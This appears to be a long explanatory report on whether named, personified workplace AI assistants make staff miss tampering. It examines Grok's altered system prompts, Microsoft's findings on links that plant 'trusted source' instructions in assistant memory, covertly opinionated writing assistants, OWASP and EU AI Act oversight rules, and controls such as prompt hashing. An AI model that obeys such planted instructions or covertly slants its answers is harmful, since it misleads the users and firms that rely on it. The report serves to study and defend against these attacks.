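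One interviewee said that people at the company "innately trust" internal things to give them the correct answer, and that they trusted AI too much. CodeWall predicted this effect, but the evidence here is one employee's impression of their colleagues. In the survey, 13 of 25 respondents said they never or rarely clicked on the sources. Some of them may have asked simple questions whose answers didn't need checking.

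Another interviewee, who managed the product, said the company told staff they could use AI at their own risk. The manager would not sell their house because of an AI answer, they said, and would talk to managers, colleagues and family first. An employer's approval may therefore matter less when a mistake would have serious consequences for the person asking.

The survey also asked about the company's older search system, which had no generative AI. Average trust was 3.92 out of 5 for the new tool and 3.72 for the old one. Both belonged to the company, so the comparison can't show how much the company's endorsement added to trust.

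### When an official voice made people more careful

An experiment with community health workers in India suggests that official backing does not always make people less careful. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, showed 61 of these workers pictures of chatbot conversations and asked whether they would follow the advice, half of which was wrong.

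The researchers presented it in four voices. One gave neutral information, and another described what most local health workers did. A third told stories about a fellow health worker, who was sometimes named. The fourth used the health department's emblem and cited its guidelines. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages and combine easy and difficult questions.

| Voice of the chatbot | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
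|---|---|---|
| Neutral information | 21 of 25 (84%) | 18 of 33 (55%) |
| Most local health workers | 23 of 29 (79%) | 20 of 29 (69%) |
| A fellow health worker | 24 of 28 (86%) | 34 of 36 (94%) |
| The health department | 35 of 39 (90%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The workers followed correct advice from the health department as readily as from any other source, but almost always rejected its wrong advice. One worker said the official style made them slow down and compare the answer with what they already knew. The friendly stories had the opposite effect, and another described agreeing with a familiar answer without stopping to think.

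The official voice was also much more formal than the others, so the tone may have mattered more than the authority behind it. The workers had an unusually good basis for comparison because the questions came from their government training, so they had a reason to doubt a health department message that contradicted it. A consultant who asks Lilli about an unfamiliar industry has no such training to check the answer against.

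The groups were small, and the workers saw still pictures instead of using a live chatbot. Even so, the very large difference between the health department and the fellow health worker suggests that an assistant that seems like a friendly peer could be riskier than one that seems like an official source. However, the stories claimed that a real colleague had followed the advice, which is stronger evidence than a human name on software.

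### Name, endorsement and habit

If McKinsey's consultants do trust Lilli too readily, its human name, the firm's endorsement and their habit of using it could each be responsible. The incident can't show which, because all three were present.

Each would lead to a different prediction. If the name matters, consultants should accept fewer wrong answers when McKinsey calls the same software something like "Knowledge Search". If endorsement matters, they should trust an in-house tool more than an identical outside one, even if neither has a human name. If habit matters, long-standing users should check answers less than new users do. Ali and colleagues found that employees came to rely on their company's tool through repeated use, and that wrong or irrelevant answers quickly put them off.

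McKinsey also lets its staff use ChatGPT, which differs from Lilli in its name, its approval for client data and the documents it can search. If consultants checked ChatGPT's answers more often than Lilli's, any of these differences could be the reason.

A fairer test would give consultants identical answers, some with planted errors, and randomly vary whether the tool had a human name and whether McKinsey had approved it. Researchers could also compare new and experienced users, although they couldn't randomly assign experience. They would need to record whether each consultant opened the original documents.

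## Assistants that were steered, and who noticed

CodeWall reported that it could have rewritten Lilli's instructions, but not that it did. In May 2025 someone rewrote the instructions of Grok, a public chatbot, and users noticed the same day because its replies had nothing to do with their questions. People notice far less when altered output stays on topic. In experiments with writing assistants that secretly favoured one side of a debate, most users thought the suggestions were balanced. Microsoft has found dozens of attempts to bias assistants by adding to their memories, but its research doesn't show how many worked.

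All of this evidence concerns tampering, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a persona, because nobody compared a personified assistant with an otherwise identical plain one.

### Grok's altered instructions

Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, replies publicly to users of Musk's social network, X, who often ask it to settle arguments. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The statement did not include the topic, the altered text or the name of the person responsible.

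Anyone reading Grok's replies could see that it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that courts, journalists and human rights groups have widely disputed. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) describes it doing so in conversations about video games, baseball and a streaming service's name change. Wired, quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, reported that many replies began with the user's question and then changed the subject.

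The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, with first documenting Grok's behaviour, on the day of the change. Many other users posted screenshots that Wednesday. CNBC Africa reported that CNBC journalists then got similar replies from several accounts, so a few faked images could not explain the screenshots.

Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok with a photo from a dog show and the question "is this true?" The reply was about white genocide. Golbeck told the Associated Press that someone had evidently "hard-coded" the answer, because chatbot replies normally vary and Grok's kept making nearly identical points. Golbeck also thought that whoever did it had mistakenly made the answer appear far more often than intended.

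The replies stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer, and someone deleted many of them. xAI published its explanation late on Thursday, nearly two days after the change. In it, the company said the change had bypassed its review process but didn't say how its staff learned of the problem. They may have spotted it before the public did.

Some people asked Grok what had happened. When CNBC asked whether someone had programmed it to discuss white genocide, its replies suggested a deliberate adjustment and referred to posts by X users and news reports about its behaviour. By Thursday morning, its replies denied that anyone had programmed it to promote such ideas. The earlier replies were closer to the truth, but they partly repeated what people had already worked out. An employee who asks a compromised agent whether someone has altered it could also get either an acknowledgement or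 a denial.

People noticed Grok's tampered replies despite its name and cheeky style. But the replies were so strange that people would probably have noticed them from any chatbot, so we can't tell from this case whether a persona makes a subtler change harder to spot.

### Less obvious changes to Grok

An earlier incident with Grok showed that altered answers can stay on topic. In February 2025, X users discovered that a change to its system prompt had stopped it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. The company reversed the change.

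An answer that leaves out two names looks normal to someone who doesn't expect them. News outlets had previously reported on Grok naming both men, so users had earlier answers to compare with the new ones.

In tests in April, Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of the two men, although xAI maintained that the system prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggests that the company may have used other means, such as further training. The change might have been deliberate or a side effect of an ordinary update. Someone who first used Grok in April would have had no reason to suspect it.

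On 15 May, the day after the unauthorised change, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. It attributed the figure to "mainstream" sources and suggested that someone might have manipulated it for political reasons. The Decoder wrote that this could have been a side effect of the altered prompt, but xAI had not confirmed a link at the time. The reply was on topic, but people recognised the problem because the death toll is well documented and widely known.

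After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts so that outsiders could review every change. This only works if the published text matches the text in use. xAI later blamed Grok's antisemitic replies of July 2025 on a prompt containing a line about not being afraid to offend people. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, could not find that line in the history of published prompts.

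### Links that plant a recommendation

Tampering can also target what an assistant has saved about a single user. In February, Microsoft (2026) described a marketing technique that it calls AI recommendation poisoning. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. Clicking it opens the visitor's own AI assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page, followed by an instruction such as "remember this company as a trusted source."

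A saved instruction can influence the assistant's answers weeks later. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a chief financial officer clicks such a button on a blog post and later asks the assistant to compare cloud providers. The assistant strongly recommends the company behind the post, and the officer's firm signs a contract worth millions.

Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts only asked the assistant to treat a website as a good source, while the most aggressive planted whole passages of advertising copy. Website owners can easily add such a button with free software.

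These are counts of attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or how many recommendations changed as a result. It says the technique's effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

The number of people affected could therefore be large or close to zero. Suppose one of these links reaches 10,000 employees. If 2 per cent click it and their assistants save the instruction half the time, 100 people will have an assistant with an altered memory. If 0.1 per cent click it and the assistants save the instruction one time in 20, the expected number is 0.5. Both sets of rates are invented, and Microsoft's figures are compatible with either.

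The research also can't show whether users would notice a biased recommendation. Microsoft found the prompts by examining links rather than the assistants' answers, and it doesn't say how long the links had been in circulation. It recommends that security teams search for links to AI assistants containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source", and every prompt it found used similar language. If its researchers searched the same way, they would have missed any prompt that avoided such words.

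A biased recommendation would probably not seem out of place. In tests without human participants, *Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that planted memories affected models' answers on related tasks far more often than on unrelated ones. The financial officer would see the favoured provider in an answer about cloud providers, where a provider's name is expected, rather than in a meeting summary.

Evidence of tampering is easier to find outside the assistant's answer. Holding the cursor over the button shows the full link, including the hidden request, and many assistants let users view and delete what the assistant has saved. Microsoft recommends both checks. It also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and provide references, but this check is weaker because a compromised assistant would be choosing the references.

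If an assistant keeps a separate memory for each user, a colleague who asks the same question may get a different answer, which could reveal the bias. But an assistant like Heath Ledger, which a finance team reaches through a shared inbox, might keep one memory for everyone. The whole team would then get the same biased recommendation, and comparing answers would make it look more reliable.

### Writing assistants with a hidden opinion

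Researchers running an experiment know exactly what they altered and can ask every user about it, so experiments can show things that Microsoft's counts can't. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The rest had a writing assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. They could accept the suggestion word by word or ignore it.

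The researchers set the assistant to argue that social media is good for society for half of these people and bad for the other half, by adding an instruction to each participant's text before sending it to the model. At first the model tended to drop the assigned opinion if the participant argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. Participants did not see either instruction. This closely resembles tampering with a system prompt, although these participants had never used the assistant when it was behaving normally.

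People whose assistant favored social media were about twice as likely as people without one to argue that social media is good, and the assistant that opposed it had a similar effect in the other direction. Haste explains only part of this. On a scale from −1 to 1, the assistant moved the opinion in people's posts by 0.38 when they spent less than 160 seconds writing, and still by 0.20 when they spent four to six minutes.

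The assistants also changed the opinions people reported. In a survey after the writing task, 45 per cent of people who had used the positive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The average shift was 0.22 standard deviations with the positive assistant and 0.19 with the negative one. A shift of 0.22 means the average user of the positive assistant had a more favourable opinion than about 59 per cent of people who wrote alone. Having an assistant can't by itself explain these results, because the two versions moved people in opposite directions.

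Few people noticed the slant. When the assistant's suggestions supported what participants already believed, only 10 per cent disagreed that they were "balanced and reasonable". When the suggestions opposed their view, 30 per cent disagreed, but more than half still thought the suggestions were balanced. People's own opinions evidently helped them notice the slant, but not very much.

Even these figures may overstate how many people detected the slant. As in HAT-Lab, nobody used an honest assistant for comparison, so some of the 10 per cent might have called any assistant unbalanced. Jakesch and colleagues also asked participants about their original opinion only at the end, after the assistant had influenced some of their answers.

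Jakesch and colleagues presented a biased assistant as a support tool with no persona, and most participants failed to notice the bias. So a firm can't expect staff to notice that an assistant is biased just because it has no persona.

The researchers considered whether people had gone along with the assistant out of social obligation, as they might with a person. Participants' comments gave little sign of this, and the researchers pointed out that they had not personified the assistant. An assistant presented as a named colleague might add this kind of pressure to the influence the plain tool already had, but the experiment couldn't test that.

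### A larger study, and warnings that did not help

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published a follow-up in *Science Advances* in March 2026. It had two experiments with 2,582 participants in total, according to Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026).

In one study, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and others read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing without its help. On a five-point scale, people who used the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. An average shift of that size could mean, for example, that half the people moved by one point and the rest didn't move.

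The assistant had a stronger effect than the list, so the arguments alone don't seem to explain its influence. This matters for offices because many employees draft documents with AI instead of receiving finished ones. A manager who uses a biased assistant to write a comparison of two suppliers may come to believe the comparison, even while thinking of the assistant as a tool and the text as their own.

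Dolan reports that attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent of users who accepted none of the suggested words. But Williams-Ceci told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, which could also mean that the average across all users shifted. People who reject every suggestion may also differ from other participants in ways that affect their opinions.

The other experiment gave firmer evidence that individuals changed their minds, because the researchers asked its 1,097 participants for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now using GPT-4, leaned left or right depending on the topic. People who used it moved from their original opinions towards its position, while people in the control group did not.

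Most users again missed the bias. About three quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In the article's example, a participant began with "In my view", and the assistant added the argument that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. That argument is common in the real debate, so it might not seem suspicious. A reader would have to see many suggestions to realise that the opposing arguments never appeared.

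The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. According to Science News, a disclaimer like ChatGPT's, which tells users it can make mistakes, did not protect people either.

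Advance disclosure made no significant difference in the e-book experiment either, but DISARM's labels, which appeared during the chat, greatly reduced the chatbot's influence. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings need to appear alongside the biased suggestions. The comparison isn't exact, because DISARM's labels were also more specific, and its users were getting advice rather than writing essays.

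The opinions in the writing experiments can't be wrong in the way an invoice can, since a person who changes their mind about the death penalty has not necessarily made a mistake. Each participant also used the assistant for only one short task, and the researchers do not know whether the shift in opinion lasts or grows with repeated use.

### What makes tampering visible

| What changed in the output | On topic? | What people could compare it with | Who noticed |
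|---|---|---|---|
| Grok stopped naming Musk and Trump, February 2025 | Yes | Grok's earlier answers | X users |
| Grok brought up "white genocide", 14 May 2025 | No | The question, and replies to other users | X users and journalists, the same day |
| Grok doubted the Holocaust death toll, 15 May 2025 (cause unconfirmed) | Yes | The historical record | Users and the press |
| An assistant may favour a company after a user clicks a link | Usually | The link, the saved memory and independent reviews | Microsoft found the links, but reported no cases of users noticing a biased answer |
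| A writing assistant argued for one side, 2023 experiment | Yes | The user's own opinion | 10 to 30 per cent of users called it unbalanced |

Irrelevance was the easiest sign to spot, because a person needs no knowledge of South Africa to see that a reply about it doesn't answer a question about baseball. But an attacker can avoid it. If the altered prompt had affected only questions about South Africa, far fewer people would have seen a changed reply, and they would have had less reason to find it odd. Platformer predicted in 2025 that later interventions would be more subtle and more relevant to the question.

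Grok's large public audience also helped. Suppose each user has only a 1 per cent chance of recognising an altered answer and reporting it. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one person reports it is:

5 users: 1 − 0.99⁵ = about 5 per cent

500 users: 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = about 99 per cent

Even with many users, tampering can go unnoticed if nobody connects their reports. On X, people could see one another's screenshots and realise that the same subject kept appearing in answers to unrelated questions. Most workplace chats are private, and a consultant who gets a strange answer from Lilli may rephrase the question without telling anyone.

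Checking an output against an outside standard, such as the death toll of the Holocaust or a purchase order, can expose a change even when it is on topic and affects only one person. Opinions about the death penalty have no such standard, which helps explain why the writing assistants were so hard to catch. The same difficulty would arise in an office if an altered assistant described one supplier as more dependable than another. A manager could check delivery records, but would first have to suspect that the description was wrong.

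A false invoice memo from Heath Ledger would be on topic, and perhaps only one manager would read it, so only the purchase order would remain of these safeguards.

### Incidents that nobody discovers

The known incidents are a biased sample, because an alteration has to be discovered before anyone can report it. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers alter 100 assistants, making 20 of them go off topic and 80 give subtly biased answers. If people discover 90 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second, the public will hear about:

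Off-topic changes: 20 × 0.90 = 18

Subtle changes: 80 × 0.05 = 4

Obvious cases would make up about 82 per cent of the 22 known cases, but only 20 per cent of the total. Someone who studied the known cases would therefore conclude that tampering is usually obvious.

Grok's change in May was also much more newsworthy than most because it involved a famous owner, a heated political subject and replies that anyone could read. A firm that discovers altered invoice memos can fix them without telling the public, so even some incidents that people notice never reach researchers.

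## Rules and checks for named assistants

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has an entry on people trusting AI agents too readily, which covers both tampering and ordinary errors. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of certain AI systems, also addresses this problem and mentions automation bias by name. Neither OWASP's recommendations nor Article 14 would stop a company from giving its assistant a human name.

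### OWASP's entry on trust

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications (December 2025), which drew on more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners, lists "human-agent trust exploitation" as its ninth risk. The launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), describes confident, polished explanations that misled people into approving harmful actions. Microsoft adds "authority bias", the tendency to defer to whoever seems to be in charge, which could matter for an assistant with a job title.

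The training company SecureFlag's guide to the entry, *Human-Agent Trust Exploitation Vulnerability in LLM*, links the risk to humanlike behaviour. Agents can sound confident, helpful and emotionally aware, so people start to trust them as they would a human expert. In its example, an attacker gets a poisoned invoice into a company's system. The finance assistant recommends an urgent payment and gives a convincing reason, and a manager approves it without checking the bank details. The records show only that the manager approved the payment, so investigators may overlook the assistant's part in it.

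It is unclear how often this happens. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name a real incident for six of the ten risks, but not for this one. *OWASP ASI09*, by the security software vendor PointGuard AI, describes invoice fraud of this kind as having happened "in production", whereas SecureFlag presents it as a scenario. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) sorts 451 records by OWASP's categories, but warns that the categories are for searching the records, not for estimating real-world risk. It uses the ninth category whenever a person over-relies on "deceptive or incorrect" output and takes the consequential action. That would include both a manager who signs a misread invoice and one who signs a tampered memo.

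In the article *Preventing Human-Agent Trust Exploitation in AI Agents*, software developer Velida quotes OWASP's nine recommendations. Some help only if an employee pays attention, while others could expose tampering or limit its damage even if no one does.

| OWASP's recommendation | What it could mean for an invoice assistant | Does it depend on the manager's attention? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit confirmation | More than one approval for a risky payment | Yes |
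| Tamper-proof logs | A permanent record of every memo and approval | No, but someone has to read the log |
| Behavioural monitoring | Software that watches for exposed data and risky actions | No |
| Reporting suspicious behaviour | A button that triggers a review or restricts the assistant | Yes |
| Adjusting oversight to the risk | Labels such as "unverified source", and staff training | Mostly |
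| Provenance | A verifiable source and time for each figure, and a block on actions without them | Not for the block |
| Separating preview from effect | Opening a memo can't schedule a payment | No |
| Interface safeguards | Red borders on risky recommendations, and no manipulative language | Yes |
| Detecting departures from the plan | An alert if the assistant skips the purchase-order search | No |

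None of the nine mentions a name, a job title or a place on the organisational chart. The closest is the advice to avoid "persuasive or emotionally manipulative language" in safety-critical work, which fits the evidence on warm chatbots better than a ban on names would. Velida goes further in an app that answers questions about personal health data. The app has no avatar or emotional language, and its agent is called BiotrackrChatAgent. Velida reasons that praise such as "Great job on your steps!" increases trust by creating a personal connection. That is plausible, but Velida didn't test it.

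Tampering can also switch off a "low certainty" label if the assistant decides when to show it. OWASP partly anticipates this problem by asking for plain-language risk summaries that the model did not generate. Velida's app has a warning that the model can't alter, but because the warning never changes, it can't show which memo is false.

### What Article 14 covers

Article 14 applies only to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. In employment, these include systems for recruiting and selecting candidates, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring or evaluating their performance. An assistant that ranks CVs, like the one in HAT-Lab's hiring task, would normally be covered. Heath Ledger would not, because processing invoices isn't on the list, though using it to score the accounts clerks' performance would be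 covered.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the workplace systems above, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. *Article 14*, an annotated copy of the text on a website about the Act, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. For AI in products, such as machinery, that already have their own EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page has the amended text. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must supply it in a form that lets the people overseeing it do the following, as appropriate:

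- understand its limits and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Personas complicate this division. A firm might buy a CV-screening program with no persona, name it Grace and list it as a member of the recruitment team. If recruiters then check its rankings less, the cause is the firm's decision to personify it, which the provider may know nothing about.

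Awareness of a bias doesn't remove it. People who were warned in advance about a slanted writing assistant were influenced as much as people who weren't. Article 14 of the EU AI Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. The Act does not extend that rule to hiring.

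The duty to monitor for anomalies could help expose tampering, but only if the person monitoring can see the anomaly. Article 15 of the Act deals with attackers more directly, requiring high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs.

### Measures that rely on staff

Calling an assistant a tool takes almost no effort, but the likely benefit is small. The ALEX-3 experiment found an effect only at firms with agents on the organization chart. Even if that estimate is exactly right, the tool label would raise recall from 0.30 to 0.37, so managers would still miss 63 errors in 100. The result also doesn't show what would happen if a firm renamed an assistant its staff had known for a year.

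A firm that wants its assistant to seem less human might do better to remove its voice. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), an online experiment with 2,165 people in the United States, participants found a simulated language model more humanlike when it spoke its answers as well as displaying them. But how human a system seems is only indirect evidence of how carefully people check it.

The case for a named human owner rests partly on a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which Wiles and colleagues cite. It found that people put more effort into scrutinising information when they expect someone to evaluate their judgment. One manager interviewed by Wiles and colleagues, however, said of AI mistakes, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." If the review's finding carries over to AI assistants, someone has to check how well the owner reviews the assistant's work, as well as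 putting the owner's name on a chart.

Wiles and colleagues also borrow a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to approve something, and real authority, the effective control that comes from having the information. The manager who signs Heath Ledger's packets has formal authority over the payment. But if the manager reads only the memo, whoever controls the memo has most of the real authority. An owner therefore needs easy access to the purchase orders and should receive notice when someone changes the assistant's instructions.

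Independent verification has a stronger basis, because a purchase order for £4,800 will show that an invoice is inflated, however persuasive the memo is. The firm can also make the check compulsory, so it doesn't depend on anyone becoming suspicious. A rule to check every invoice above £5,000 against its purchase order would catch the £8,400 stationery bill in the first month, but a supplier who learned the rule could charge £4,900 for goods worth £3,000.

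Random checks are harder to evade. If the firm checks a random 10 per cent of its invoices, the chance of checking at least one of a supplier's twelve monthly bills is:

1 − 0.9¹² = 0.72

With 500 invoices a month, that means 50 checks. The firm could combine the two rules, checking every large payment and a random sample of the rest. Staff can still do the checks badly. Li and colleagues' results support making checks easy, so a separate program should retrieve the purchase order and show it next to the memo.

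### Measures that detect tampering without staff

A firm can also monitor the assistant's instructions directly. D'Angelo points out that an edit to a prompt stored in a database takes effect without a software release, so it can bypass the usual review of new code. D'Angelo recommends auditing any prompts stored this way, along with the rules that determine which documents the assistant retrieves and who may see them.

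A basic control on prompt changes works as follows:

1. Two people approve the text of the system prompt, and the firm stores a copy outside the assistant's database.
2. A program calculates a hash of the approved text, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character.
3. The program regularly calculates the hash of the prompt in use and compares the two.
4. If they differ, it alerts someone who can't edit the prompt, and the assistant returns to the approved version.

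Investigators can also use the saved versions to see exactly what changed and which memos the assistant wrote in the meantime. This control would have suited the weakness CodeWall reported in Lilli, as long as an intruder in the database could not also reach the approved copy or switch off the alert. Records need the same protection. Velida points out that administrators could modify the health app's logs, and recommends storage in which nobody can change or delete an entry.

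Velida's app loads its prompt when it starts, and users can't change the text while the app is running. But someone with access to where the prompt is stored could edit it, and the edit would take effect at the next restart.

Comparing the assistant with a known-good copy checks its behavior as well as its instructions. The firm keeps a copy with the approved prompt, model and memory, gives both the same invoices, and investigates any differences in their recommendations. It should compare decisions and amounts rather than wording, because language models often phrase the same answer differently.

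Suppose the two copies disagree on 1 per cent of invoices for reasons other than tampering. In a month with 500 invoices, that is about 5 disagreements. If someone has altered the live assistant to approve one supplier's inflated bill, there will be about 6. A person can examine 6 invoices far more carefully than 500. A fixed set of test invoices would be cheaper to run, but it would not reveal this change unless it included an invoice from that supplier.

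The controls fail in different places. For an inflated invoice, they should perform roughly as follows.

| What the attacker altered | Alert on prompt changes | Comparison with a known-good copy | Check against the purchase order |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it |
| Hidden instructions in the invoice | Misses it | Probably misses it, because both copies read the invoice | Detects it |
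| The assistant's memory | Misses it | Detects it if the copy has a separate memory | Detects it |
| The purchase-order search | Misses it | Detects it if the copy uses a separate search | Detects it if the checker doesn't use the altered search |
| The model's weights | Misses it | Detects it if the copy has the original weights | Detects it |

An ordinary program can do much of the last check by comparing the invoice amount with the purchase order. It has no natural-language instructions for an attacker to override, and its accuracy doesn't decline with repetition. It is less useful for work without a definite right answer.

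Software can also look for missing steps. If the assistant in Velida's app gives specific health figures without calling the program that retrieves them, the answer is almost certainly invented. A memo stating that a price matches the purchase order is suspect if Heath Ledger never opened it. An altered assistant could still evade this check by opening the purchase order and ignoring it.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment measuring how often these controls catch tampering in a workplace assistant. The argument for them is that comparing two hashes gives the same result however busy a manager is and whatever the assistant is called. But they work only if someone responds to the alert and the approved version contains no harmful changes. If an insider persuaded colleagues to approve a harmful edit, the edited version would become the new known-good copy.

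### The case for keeping a persona

A name helps staff know where to send an invoice and helps the maintenance team identify which program made an error. A descriptive name such as "Invoice Processor" would do both, so the case for a human name depends mostly on whether it makes people more willing to use the assistant.

The ALEX-3 experiment gives little support for this. In the AI-tool group, 89 per cent of managers already wanted to adopt AI tools. The figure was 1.6 percentage points lower with the AI-employee description, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Given the margin of error, the description is unlikely to have raised the figure by more than about 4 points. But the figure had little room to rise, and a persona might do more to persuade reluctant staff, as the research on a named financial adviser suggested.

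Wiles and colleagues found no clear evidence that presenting an assistant as an employee makes managers more willing to help it improve. They asked whether managers would give feedback or coaching to improve the source of the drafts. In the AI-tool group, 84 per cent said they would. The figure was 8.4 points higher for the human Alex but only 2.7 points higher for the AI employee, ALEX-3, and the smaller increase could easily be due to chance. The AI-employee description also did not make managers significantly more willing to let an AI system make decisions by itself, so the experiment gives no clear sign that personification leads firms to grant more autonomy.

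People wrote more messages to the humanlike chatbot in the six-country experiment. Whether that is good for a firm depends on what people use the chatbot for. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that designers should aim for appropriate reliance instead of maximum acceptance. An agent can sound warm and confident without being competent, so a persona that increases use may increase it just as much for tasks the assistant does badly.

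According to INSEAD Knowledge, people base their trust mainly on an AI system itself when it seems to act on its own, and think more about whether its designer is trustworthy when it doesn't. If this is right, a persona could make staff think less about the people who control the assistant. For example, a manager who thinks of an assistant named "Heath Ledger" as a colleague may be less likely to wonder who last changed it than one who thinks of "Invoice Processor" as something the IT department runs. No experiment has tested whether this makes tampering harder to notice.

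Keeping the assistant's name is less risky for a firm if a separate program checks the purchase orders, because what staff think of the assistant doesn't affect how that program works.

### Testing two labels with planted errors

A firm can test whether an assistant's name affects how many errors its own staff catch by planting false memos in their normal work. For example, it could randomly assign half its reviewers to receive memos from "Emma" and the other half to receive identical memos from "Invoice Processor", then count how many false memos each group catches. The firm would need to make sure that none of the false memos could lead to a real payment.

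The number of planted errors depends on the size of the effect the firm wants to detect. Suppose it wants to detect the fall in recall from the ALEX-3 experiment, from 0.37 to 0.30. The usual standard is a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when there is none, and 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that exists. With p₁ and p₂ for the two recall rates, the number of errors needed for each label is:

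n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. Filling in the recall rates gives:

n = 7.84 × (0.2331 + 0.2100) ÷ 0.0049 = about 709

So the firm needs roughly 700 planted errors for each label, or 1,400 in all. Detecting a smaller effect takes far more, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. If the true fall is 0.05 instead of 0.07, the firm needs about 1,400 for each label.

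The formula assumes that each result is independent, which isn't true when one person reviews several errors. A careful reviewer may catch 15 of 20 errors and a hurried one only 2. If chance puts more careful reviewers in the "Invoice Processor" group, that label will look better than it is. The firm needs more reviewers, because giving the same people more errors won't correct the imbalance.

Statisticians allow for this by multiplying n by the design effect:

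Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of errors per reviewer. The correlation ρ measures how similar one reviewer's results are to each other, from 0 if they are no more alike than results from different people to 1 if each reviewer catches either everything or nothing. With 20 errors each, the requirements are:

| Correlation (ρ) | Design effect | Errors per label | Reviewers per label |
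|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 709 | 36 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | about 1,380 | 70 |
| 0.10 | 2.90 | about 2,060 | 103 |
| 0.20 | 4.80 | about 3,400 | 171 |

The firm won't know its correlation in advance, but it can estimate it from a small first round.

It can reduce these numbers by giving every reviewer both labels, with ten errors under each, in random order, so that each person serves as their own comparison. If the label affects everyone about equally and the correlation is 0.10, the requirement falls to about 640 errors per label, or 64 reviewers in total instead of 206. But people who receive memos from both "Heath Ledger" and "Invoice Processor" may guess the purpose of the test. Using separate groups doesn't fully prevent this, since colleagues talk to each other.

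To imitate tampering, the firm should make the figures in each false memo agree with one another and contradict only the purchase order. It should also count false alarms and record whether each reviewer opened the purchase order.

Many finance departments are too small to compare labels fairly. With ten reviewers per label, 20 errors each and a correlation of 0.10, a firm could reliably detect only a very large fall in recall, from 0.37 to about 0.16. It could still estimate the overall recall of all 20 reviewers to within about 8 percentage points. If they catch only a third of the false memos, the firm has good reason to automate the purchase-order check before it knows whether the name makes a difference.
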